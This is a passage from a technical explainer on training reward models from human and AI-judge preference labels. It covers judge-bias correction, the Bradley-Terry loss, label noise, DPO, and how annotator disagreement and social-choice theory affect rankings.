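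a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels, and S measures the variation in human labels that the judge's labels do not explain.

In the example, suppose the judge and people disagree on 20% of the shared pairs. With 200 human labels and a bias of 12 points, the best a is about 0.95, so the developer should apply nearly all of the correction. With only 20 labels, the best a falls to 0.64 because the correction is much less certain. With 200 labels but a bias of 2 points, it is about 0.33.

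A developer does not know the true bias in advance, so for reward models the method adjusts a and b throughout training. It splits each batch of human-labelled pairs in half and compares the updates from the two halves to help distinguish consistent bias from chance. This adds only a modest amount of computation. In experiments with scarce human labels, on models of up to 3 billion parameters, the method did better than earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label.

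The theory assumes that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the whole dataset, which conflicts with sending selected pairs to people. If people label only the complicated prompts, H − J measures the judge's errors on complicated prompts, and applying it to the whole dataset could make the labels for simple ones worse. A developer who wants to use both methods should also have people label a random sample.

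### What agreement with people proves

ABC-Align treats human labels as the truth, and so do most tests of AI judges. Suppose people prefer a confident wrong answer on 15% of pairs and choose correctly on the rest. A judge that is always right will agree with them 85% of the time, while one that repeats all their mistakes will agree 100%. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement will therefore pick the worse one. Correcting the better judge with human labels would teach the reward model the mistakes the judge had avoided.

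High agreement is therefore good evidence that a judge can stand in for a particular group of annotators. To interpret the agreement rate, a developer also needs to know how often those annotators agree with one another. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a panel of human reviewers, and uses the agreement between individual reviewers and the panel as the standard. This comparison is sensible as long as the panel's score excludes the reviewer being measured.

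Agreement can also look high because one answer is much more common. In a small pilot test in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with the human label for safety risk 72.2% of the time, but it identified none of the 11 risky outputs. Always giving the most common label would have scored 79.6%. The judge was a small model and had written some of the outputs itself, so the test is weak evidence about leading judges, but it shows why a developer should check rare, serious cases separately. With preference pairs, developers can prevent the same problem by putting the chosen completion first in half the pairs and second in the other half, so that a judge that always picks the first scores 50%.

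Having a person review only the cases where two AI judges disagree saves effort but misses the mistakes both judges make. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to classify research papers, had a person review cases where two models disagreed about whether a paper belonged in the study. The reviewer sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This is useful evidence about those disagreements, but it doesn't show how often both models were wrong. Also reviewing a random sample of the cases where the judges agree could reveal such mistakes.

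Finding errors that AI judges and people share requires evidence other than their judgements. For code, that may be a thorough set of tests. For factual answers, the developer can plant known errors and see whether the judge catches them. Collecting more opinions doesn't replace this evidence. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, far more than *TASTE*, but its labels still come from reviewers' scores.

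The discussions in *TASTE* suggest that outside evidence could settle only some of the researchers' disagreements. By the team's AI-assisted classification, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, which closer reading would fix. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would generalise, and running the experiment could show who was right. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty or ease of execution, which no experiment would settle. A model that is good at predicting which experiments will work may still disagree with researchers about which are worth running.

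## Fitting a reward model to the pairs

Training treats a person's label and an AI judge's label in the same way. Each label records a preference for one completion over another, and the reward model learns from many thousands of them to score any completion, including ones nobody has compared. Most developers do this with the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the resulting objective the most common one for reward models.

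### From a hidden score to a probability

The formula follows from a simple account of how an annotator chooses, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, spell out. (This is the published version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.) Suppose every completion of a prompt has a fixed score r. The annotator does not perceive the score exactly, but forms an impression r + e, where e is a random error, and picks the completion that makes the better impression. The probability of choosing A over B is then

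P(A over B) = P(r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B) = P(e_B − e_A < r_A − r_B)

The rest depends on how the difference between the two errors varies. If it follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the probability becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Normal errors would instead give a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, whose curve has nearly the same shape. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version became standard because it is convenient and fits data somewhat better.

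In their account, each annotator has their own error, so the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. The formula is the same if one person's impressions vary from moment to moment. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish these two sources of randomness.

### The loss and the output head

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels gives the probability of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair therefore contributes the loss

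L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen completion and y_r the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the chosen completion pulls ahead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences, and values the Bradley-Terry model for the simplicity of this loss, not as a full account of why preferences vary.

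The score comes from an output head, a small addition to a language model. The language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Because it processes tokens from left to right, only the last token's list can reflect the whole completion. The output head multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight and adds up the results. Lambert describes this as the most common design. Training adjusts both the head and the language model.

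The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for that prompt does not change it. A score of 4 for an answer about tax may therefore describe a worse answer than a score of −2 for a poem. InstructGPT's adjustment, which gave the demonstrations an average score of zero, fixed the overall level of the scores but not the level for each prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model whose scores on one benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and they warn that such scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Shifting the scores of all completions of a prompt equally does not change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, but it can change which demonstrations a developer keeps when selecting those that score above a threshold.

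### One comparison per completion

Statisticians designed the Bradley-Terry model for competitors who meet many times. On Chatbot Arena, 130 language models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. In reward-model data, a completion often appears in only one comparison. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the preferred completion's score rises further above the other's, so if every completion had its own free score, the best-fitting gap between the two would be infinite.

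The reward model computes every score with the same parameters, which prevents this. When it cannot distinguish two kinds of pair whose labels conflict, it predicts an intermediate probability that approximates the share of annotators who prefer each kind of completion. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's scores approach the true ones, up to a constant, given enough comparisons and some conditions on how smoothly the true scores vary.

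The protection weakens if the model sees the same pairs repeatedly, because it can then memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones. The *Llama 2* team made only one pass through its comparisons after finding that training for longer could cause overfitting. Lambert calls a single pass the most common practice.

Each of InstructGPT's rankings gave between 6 and 36 pairs drawn from the same few completions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs, each completion in a ranking of nine could affect eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted before the first pass over the data ended. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch and averaging their losses. The model then had to score each completion only once, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine from counting six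 times as much as a ranking of four.

The 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 separate judgements would. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine completions, but about 69 billion ways to label 36 pairs independently. The Plackett-Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It treats the annotator as choosing the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. For two completions, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

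*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a smaller version of the same arrangement. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen completion to improve it, so the edited version ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Meta's team put each prompt and its shuffled completions into a single sequence, which made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

### What the formula assumes about annotators

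The derivation gives each completion a single score, which is the same for all annotators and does not depend on the alternative. A developer can check one consequence of this by comparing three completions. If annotators choose A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also choose B over C 80% of the time, the scores imply that they choose A over C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. If they actually choose A over C 85% of the time, no set of scores can match all three percentages.

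A set of scores also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. If annotators make each of these choices two-thirds of the time, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts that either response in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, even though annotators favoured one in every pair. InstructGPT's data could not reveal such cycles within a ranking, because a ranking places responses in order from best to worst.

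The formula also implies that people disagree more as two scores get closer. *Llama 2* offers some support for this. Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was. On the helpfulness test set, Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator for 81% of pairs rated "significantly better", 68% rated "better", 61% rated "slightly better" and 55% rated "negligibly better" or unsure. The team also reports that annotators agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs.

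But a large gap between two scores means that annotators choose reliably, not that the difference is important. Suppose that 95% of annotators reject an answer with a misspelled name, while only 60% notice a dangerous dose in another answer and reject it. The misspelling lowers the score by 2.9 points and the dangerous dose by 0.4. Training on these scores rewards a policy much more for fixing the spelling than for correcting the dose.

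Finally, the model assumes that errors have the same spread for every annotator and every subject. An annotator whose errors are twice as large chooses as if every gap between completions were half as wide. On a pair where a colleague would choose the better completion 88% of the time, this annotator would choose it 73% of the time. The standard loss pools their labels as though they came from the same source. It also treats lasting differences in what annotators want as noise.

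### What a wrong label does

If the reward model scores one completion 3 points above another, the loss is 0.05 when the label agrees and 3.05 when the annotator clicked on the wrong completion. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the model assigned to the label, which is 0.047 for the correct label and 0.953 for the reversed one. The gradient is therefore about 20 times as large for the reversed label.

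This is reasonable if annotators really disagree about such pairs. With one reversed label for every 20 correct ones, the pulls balance and the gap stays at 3, which is right for a preference that 95% of people share. It is a problem when the reversed labels are mistakes. If one completion is obviously better and should score 8 points higher, the Bradley-Terry model predicts one contrary label in about 3,000. People misclick much more often than that, and an error rate of 5% keeps the gap near 3.

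Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They reasoned that people make some errors however large the difference is. The predicted probability becomes

P = 0.9 · σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05

With the allowance for random clicks, a true preference of 90% appears in the labels as 86%, and no preference can appear stronger than 95%. The allowance also weakens the effect of labels that contradict a large gap in the reward model's scores. If the model scores one response 8 points above the other and the annotator prefers the lower-scored one, that label has almost its full effect on training under the plain formula, but only 0.6% of its full effect under this one, because a random click is a likely explanation. The disadvantage is that when the reward model is confidently wrong, the labels that would correct it also have little effect.

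### Error that keeps the order

Let p be the probability that annotators mean to choose A over B. Suppose that some accident reverses a share ε of the labels, where ε is less than one half and is the same for all completions. The recorded labels then favour A with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Because the factor 1 − 2ε lies between 0 and 1, q is on the same side of one half as p, but closer to it. The better completion still gets most of the labels, but by a smaller margin. Christiano and colleagues' allowance corresponds to ε = 5%, since a random answer matches the intended one half the time. At that rate, a gap of 2.2 shrinks to 1.8, and a gap of 4.6 shrinks to 2.8.

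The proof covers completions that annotators compare directly. The order of completions linked only through others can still come out wrong, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. Suppose A is 4.6 points better than C, B is 2.2 points better than D, and D is 2.2 points better than C. A is the best of the four, since B is only 4.4 points better than C. If the data contain only these three comparisons, the plain loss estimates A's lead over C as 2.8 points and B's as 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, so it ranks B above A. Including the error rate in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, restores the true gaps if the rate is right.

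Another correction changes the loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimisation, which works equally well for a reward model. If L is the loss for the label as recorded and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, training minimises

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

At a gap of 3 with ε = 5%, a correct label has a corrected loss of −0.12 and a reversed one 3.2. The average over 19 correct labels and one reversed label is 0.05, the same as with clean labels. As ε approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the correction magnifies chance fluctuations. A developer also has to know ε. Disagreement between annotators doesn't directly measure it, because much of that disagreement concerns close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for.

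Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained on the original labels and 75.7% when half of them were replaced with random values. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, about chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend predicted by the theory still held, though less tidily, perhaps because more data is needed for the errors to average out. This was a favourable test, since the noise had exactly the form that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

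### Error that changes the order

The proof fails when the chance of a mistake depends on the completions. For example, 70% of annotators might choose a short correct answer over a long wrong one if they had enough time. If 40% of those people instead choose the long answer because of its length, and nobody makes the opposite mistake, the short answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. These mistakes reverse 28% of the labels. If the same share were reversed at random, the short answer would still win, with 59%.

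*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one kind of asymmetric error is harmless. Suppose annotators make no mistakes when the first completion is better but choose wrongly half the time when the second is. If the first is better in 80% of pairs, this is equivalent to reversing 10% of all labels at random. A preference for the first completion therefore doesn't change how completions are ranked, as long as a completion's position doesn't depend on its content.

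The researchers motivate their work with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to a weaker model's, regardless of quality. Their theorem does not cover this annotator, because it assumes fixed error rates below 50% and this annotator is wrong every time the weaker model's answer is better. No loss function can recover the right order from such labels alone, because the labels would be the same if GPT-4's answers were always better.

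Some methods can still help when the bias affects a minority of pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a method called GAPO on Anthropic's data after reversing some labels at random, and separately after reversing labels to favour shorter answers. In both cases, GAPO picked the preferred answer in test pairs more accurately than earlier methods designed for noisy labels. The test labels did not contain the added errors, so the experiment could measure how much those errors reduced accuracy. A developer could not measure this with a test set that shares the annotators' bias.

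### Using more than the winner

The standard loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred the winner and how many of them agreed. A soft label uses the votes by making the annotators' split the training target, just as developers can train on an AI judge's probabilities. Christiano and colleagues did this for ties, which they recorded as half a vote for each clip. Soft labels add nothing if the developer already trains on every vote separately. After a 3–1 vote for A, for example, the three losses for A and one for B add up to four times the soft-label loss. Soft labels still improve on majority voting, which records the same split as a win for A.

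The *Llama 2* team used the strength of preference by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

The margin is larger when annotators call the chosen answer much better. With a margin of 3, a pair that is already 3 points apart has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps pushing its scores apart. The team found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on clearly different answers. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

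A developer can also train the model to predict ratings instead of using comparisons. The two methods used to be hard to compare because datasets with ratings and datasets with comparisons contained different prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses by adding comparisons to *HelpSteer2*, whose helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4. After rating two responses, annotators said which they preferred and how strongly. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways on about 6,800 pairs and tested each version on RewardBench. One version used a new loss that multiplies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of preference, which has an effect like repeating the clearer pairs.

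| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The standard error of these scores is roughly half a point, so the best comparison model and the ratings model are effectively tied. This weakens the usual argument for comparisons, at least when several people rate each answer and the developer filters out the ratings that differ most. The two kinds of label still complement each other. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, and the best results came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. Ratings also have a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every answer rated below 3.

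Methods that use margins, weights or soft labels still treat every annotator as equally reliable. The method by Huang and colleagues instead estimates each person's reliability and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable people agree. In the setting listed for the paper's main comparison, an evenly split pair still counts for a little over half as much as a unanimous one. When the researchers let the weight of split pairs fall to zero, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score dropped from 38.3 to 35.5, the same as with ordinary training. They attribute the drop partly to smaller weights making every update weaker, so it does not prove that split pairs are valuable.

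With a soft label for a 3–2 vote, training widens the gap between the two scores only until it reaches 0.4, where the model gives the majority's choice a 60% probability. A weight only makes each step smaller, so repeated training would continue to push the scores apart.

### Whether only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model estimates more than developers need. A reward model used only to pick the best of several completions has to rank them correctly, but the size of the gaps between their scores doesn't matter. They propose a simpler alternative, which is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a completion won its comparison, without giving it the other completion as input. The predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the completion's score.

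They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators with error rates between 5% and 38%. Each trained model picked the best of 500 completions. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better above that rate. This is surprising, because the simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula. But the experiments trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of the text, so it is unclear whether the result holds for training a whole language model.

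Nishimori and colleagues also rely on order. They prove that if a reward model ranks all completions correctly, the policy that best balances the model's scores against the KL penalty will have a higher true reward on average than the starting policy. They recommend losses under which a correct label and a reversed one have equal and opposite effects on the gap between two completions' scores, so that the completion preferred by the majority scores higher. With enough data, such a loss makes the gap as wide as possible whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so the gap doesn't reflect the strength of the preference.

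That information matters in reinforcement learning. With β = 1, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability of the better completion relative to the other by a factor of 1.1, and a gap of 5 raises it by a factor of 148. The gaps also matter when the policy changes its general style instead of choosing completions one at a time. If a cautious style always scores 1, and a bold style scores 2 in 60% of cases and −10 in the rest, the bold style averages −2.8. A reward model that scored the failures 0 instead of −10 would keep the three outcomes in the same order, but the bold style would then average 1.2 and beat the cautious one. A correct order is therefore enough to guarantee some improvement, but not to determine how much risk the policy should take.

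### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula. Its derivation starts from the policy that best balances a reward r against the KL penalty, which has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

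r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

L = −log σ(β log [π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x)])

In DPO, a completion's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. DPO still assumes one score per completion, no cycles in preferences and the same noise for every annotator. At a score gap of 3, the loss gradient with respect to the gap is still 20 times as large for a reversed label as for a correct one. Raheja and Pochhi describe RLHF as relying on two approximations, that scores can represent comparisons and that a reward model's scores carry over to new completions. DPO removes the separate reward model, and with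 it the second approximation, but keeps the first.

It also turns score gaps directly into probabilities. If β is 0.1, a gap of 3 requires the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one to rise by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Spread over a few hundred tokens, this is a modest change to each token's probability. But when every pair has a single label, the loss always favours a wider gap, and nothing in it stops the policy from driving the rejected completion's probability towards zero. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the KL penalty shaped the ideal solution but does not actively restrain the policy during training. A variant called identity preference optimisation replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that is smallest at a fixed gap, so it penalises overshooting that gap as much as falling short of it.

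Wang and colleagues tried DPO on their comparisons with the plain, margin and multiplied losses. All three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, slightly below the starting model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning against their best reward model raised the score to 58.6 with PPO and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The REINFORCE model's answers were almost 50% longer than the DPO models', but it still scored much higher on the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, with 57.6 against about 41. The preference formula cannot explain the difference, since the DPO models and the reward model learned from the same comparisons with the same family of losses. A likelier reason is that reinforcement learning trained the policy on scored completions it had newly written, while DPO used only completions that annotators had already seen.

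## Annotators who disagree because they want different things

The standard loss treats lasting differences between annotators as noise, and this can decide which completion the reward model ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer completion A to completion B by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 6. Everyone chooses with the logistic error of the Bradley-Terry model, so the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group 0.2% of the time. A wins

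0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 ≈ 53%

of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first by 0.12 points. Yet B is worth more to annotators on average, by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units. The minority could not reverse the ranking by caring more. Even if its members preferred B by 600 units, A would still win 52.8% of the time, because the most an annotator can do is choose B every time.

B is the better choice only if 6 units mean more to one person than 2 units mean to another. The formula measures units against each person's own error, so a careful annotator with a mild preference can look like someone who cares a great deal. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case where the stakes clearly differ. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes and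 would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. The researchers use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as income in this case.

### Pooled pairs as an election

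With more than two completions, the result also depends on which other completions are compared. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three completions A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes.

| Completion | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Most annotators like A best, but the reward model ranks B first, 0.3 points ahead of A. It predicts that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, although 60% chose A. B ranks first only because the data includes comparisons with C, yet no annotator prefers C to B.

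Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled pairs ranks completions by their average win rate, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. When the loss is at its minimum, each completion's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A completion with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, a score for each completion that can vary independently, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

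*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failure of the Borda count that an option can beat every other and still lose. That isn't obviously a failure here. A developer looking for a broadly acceptable answer might prefer B, because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%.

The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the 60% pretended to rank C above B, the average win rates would become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and their favourite, A, would come first. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but people who care how a public chatbot discusses politics might have one.

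Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average utility when differences between people cancel out. Their theorem treats each person's utility for a completion as the population average plus a personal deviation. These deviations must be independent and have the same distribution for every completion, with a mild condition on its shape. The opening example does not meet these requirements because the minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's. The researchers also prove that the ranking can be wrong even when, in every pair, most people prefer the option with the higher average utility.

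### Why unlinked pairs hide the groups

More data of the same kind would not help, because very different populations can produce identical labels. Suppose half of one population ranks three completions A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second. Annotators who chose by tossing a coin would also produce the same data.

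Having more people label the same pair only measures the 50–50 split more precisely. Asking each person about that pair again distinguishes firm disagreement from random choice, though most people show some inconsistency. Asking each person about two different pairs reveals the groups. In the first population, anyone who picks A over B also picks B over C, whereas in the other, they pick C over B.

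Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise preferences cannot identify types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three completions are necessary. A ranking shows that several comparisons came from one person. Recording who labelled each pair can show the same thing when one person labels several related pairs. InstructGPT collected rankings, but its loss treated each one as a set of pairs and did not use the fact that those comparisons came from the same person. Recording an anonymous code for each annotator costs very little, but having people label enough related pairs leaves less money for new prompts.

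### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling people's preferences can lower average utility in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average utility to that of the policy the method produces. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person picks one completion over another with probability σ(k × difference in utility). With k = 5, someone who values one completion at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

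At that setting, suppose 20% of people value one special completion at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special one at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50-50, so the labels can't be used to identify the special completion. Its average utility is 0.20, while each of the others averages 0.08. With many completions, a method that has to guess will usually pick one worth 0.08.

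In the extreme version of this example, the loss is a factor of

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

or 2.5 when k is 5. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. RLHF's guarantee is worse. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of this factor, or 6.4 here, and for large k it is at least about twice the factor.

With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k when annotators compare a very different mix of completions from the one the starting policy produces. The reward model then fits common pairs accurately and rare ones poorly, and the constraint forces the policy to choose between completions from a rare pair. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two mixes match, but their result is still a reason to have annotators compare the policy's own completions.

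Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the constraint. Its goal is a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. This requires a model of win rates between pairs of completions, instead of a score for each one. These figures are all worst cases, and the theory does not show how often real annotators come close to them.

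### When everyone agrees and the score does not

A reward model can rank one completion below another even when every annotator prefers the first. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward functions, which add up fixed features of a completion using learned weights.

A simplified version of their example has two features, length and warmth. 60% of annotators value the two equally, while the rest dislike length and don't care about warmth. They compare three completions with length and warmth of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the two groups rank in opposite orders. The reward model that best fits their choices gives length a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of exactly 0. Both groups would prefer a near-copy of the third completion that is slightly shorter and warmer by twice that amount, but the reward model scores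 it lower because it is shorter. Ge and colleagues show that this fault can persist even when the training data include such near-copies.

They also prove that these reward functions can fail to reproduce a majority ranking, even when one exists and the function could represent it. Their alternative rule, which starts by counting how many other completions each completion beats by majority vote, meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes linear programs that find reward functions guaranteed to meet the same two conditions.

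Developers usually train the whole language model, which can learn new features, so the linear result does not apply directly. If each completion's score could be set independently, the reward model would respect unanimous preferences, as the Borda count does. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate them, as can neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. In their account, the model's capacity is limited, and the loss uses it mainly to fit common comparisons and large differences. For linear rewards, they show that the guarantee holds in an idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. Choosing pairs more carefully might therefore help, though real completions are hard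 to arrange this way.

### Why RLHF works anyway

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why a method that fails so many tests performs well in practice, and suggests the reason is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If exactly one annotator labels each pair of completions, and one completion wins all its comparisons, the reward model always ranks that completion first. The proof again assumes that each completion's score can be set independently of the others.

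This guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which may not match what most annotators want. In the earlier example with A, B and C, suppose a different random annotator labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, although most annotators prefer it to each rival. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so it effectively pools labels from different people, and average win rates matter again.

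Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority choice when developers collect several labels per pair. With a complete set of comparisons, the reward model then ranks completions by how many rivals they beat. A would come first in the example, and the model would respect unanimous preferences. But a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous vote. Xiao and colleagues also point out that when three people in five prefer one answer, always giving that answer ignores the other two. A policy could instead give it 60% of the time.

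Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different completions as identical, and the other from conflicts that no set of scores can resolve. In the cycle described earlier, annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A coarse model that represents A and C identically gives them the same score, so it misses the preference for C over A. A finer model can score them differently, but no scores fit the whole cycle. Richer representations therefore tend to reduce the first part of the loss and increase the second.

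In the researchers' experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A richer model can always reproduce a coarser model's scores, so its lowest achievable total loss cannot be higher. In the cycle example, equal scores fit best for both models, so their total loss is the same. The increases in the experiments probably came from imperfect fitting, and they are not a reason to make reward models deliberately crude.

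### Disagreement in real data

*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures alone don't show that annotators wanted different things. If four annotators each had an independent 83% chance of being right, they would split on 52% of pairs through mistakes alone. Annotators had strong preferences for opposing responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, and these disagreements are harder to attribute to carelessness.

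The reasons for disagreement are better evidence. The researchers read samples of disputed pairs and recorded one or more causes for each.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
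| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreements about refusals, including which of two refusals was better, were common only in MultiPref. The researchers agreed only moderately about what caused the annotators' disagreements (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). Even so, most of the disagreements seem to concern style or missing information about the user, and relatively few moral or political values. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit some users.

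Reward models did not clearly distinguish these disputes from agreement. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's averaged ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 points apart when most of them called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement. Models trained on every individual label favoured one response less strongly, but they still did not separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

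PRISM records who gave each rating, so researchers can look for lasting differences between people. If the same people kept preferring shorter answers across conversations, that would be evidence that their choices reflect a stable preference and not just noise.

### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to predict how much opinions of a completion vary as well as its average score. In the simplest version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each completion a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts

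P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training needs only ordinary pairs. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores.

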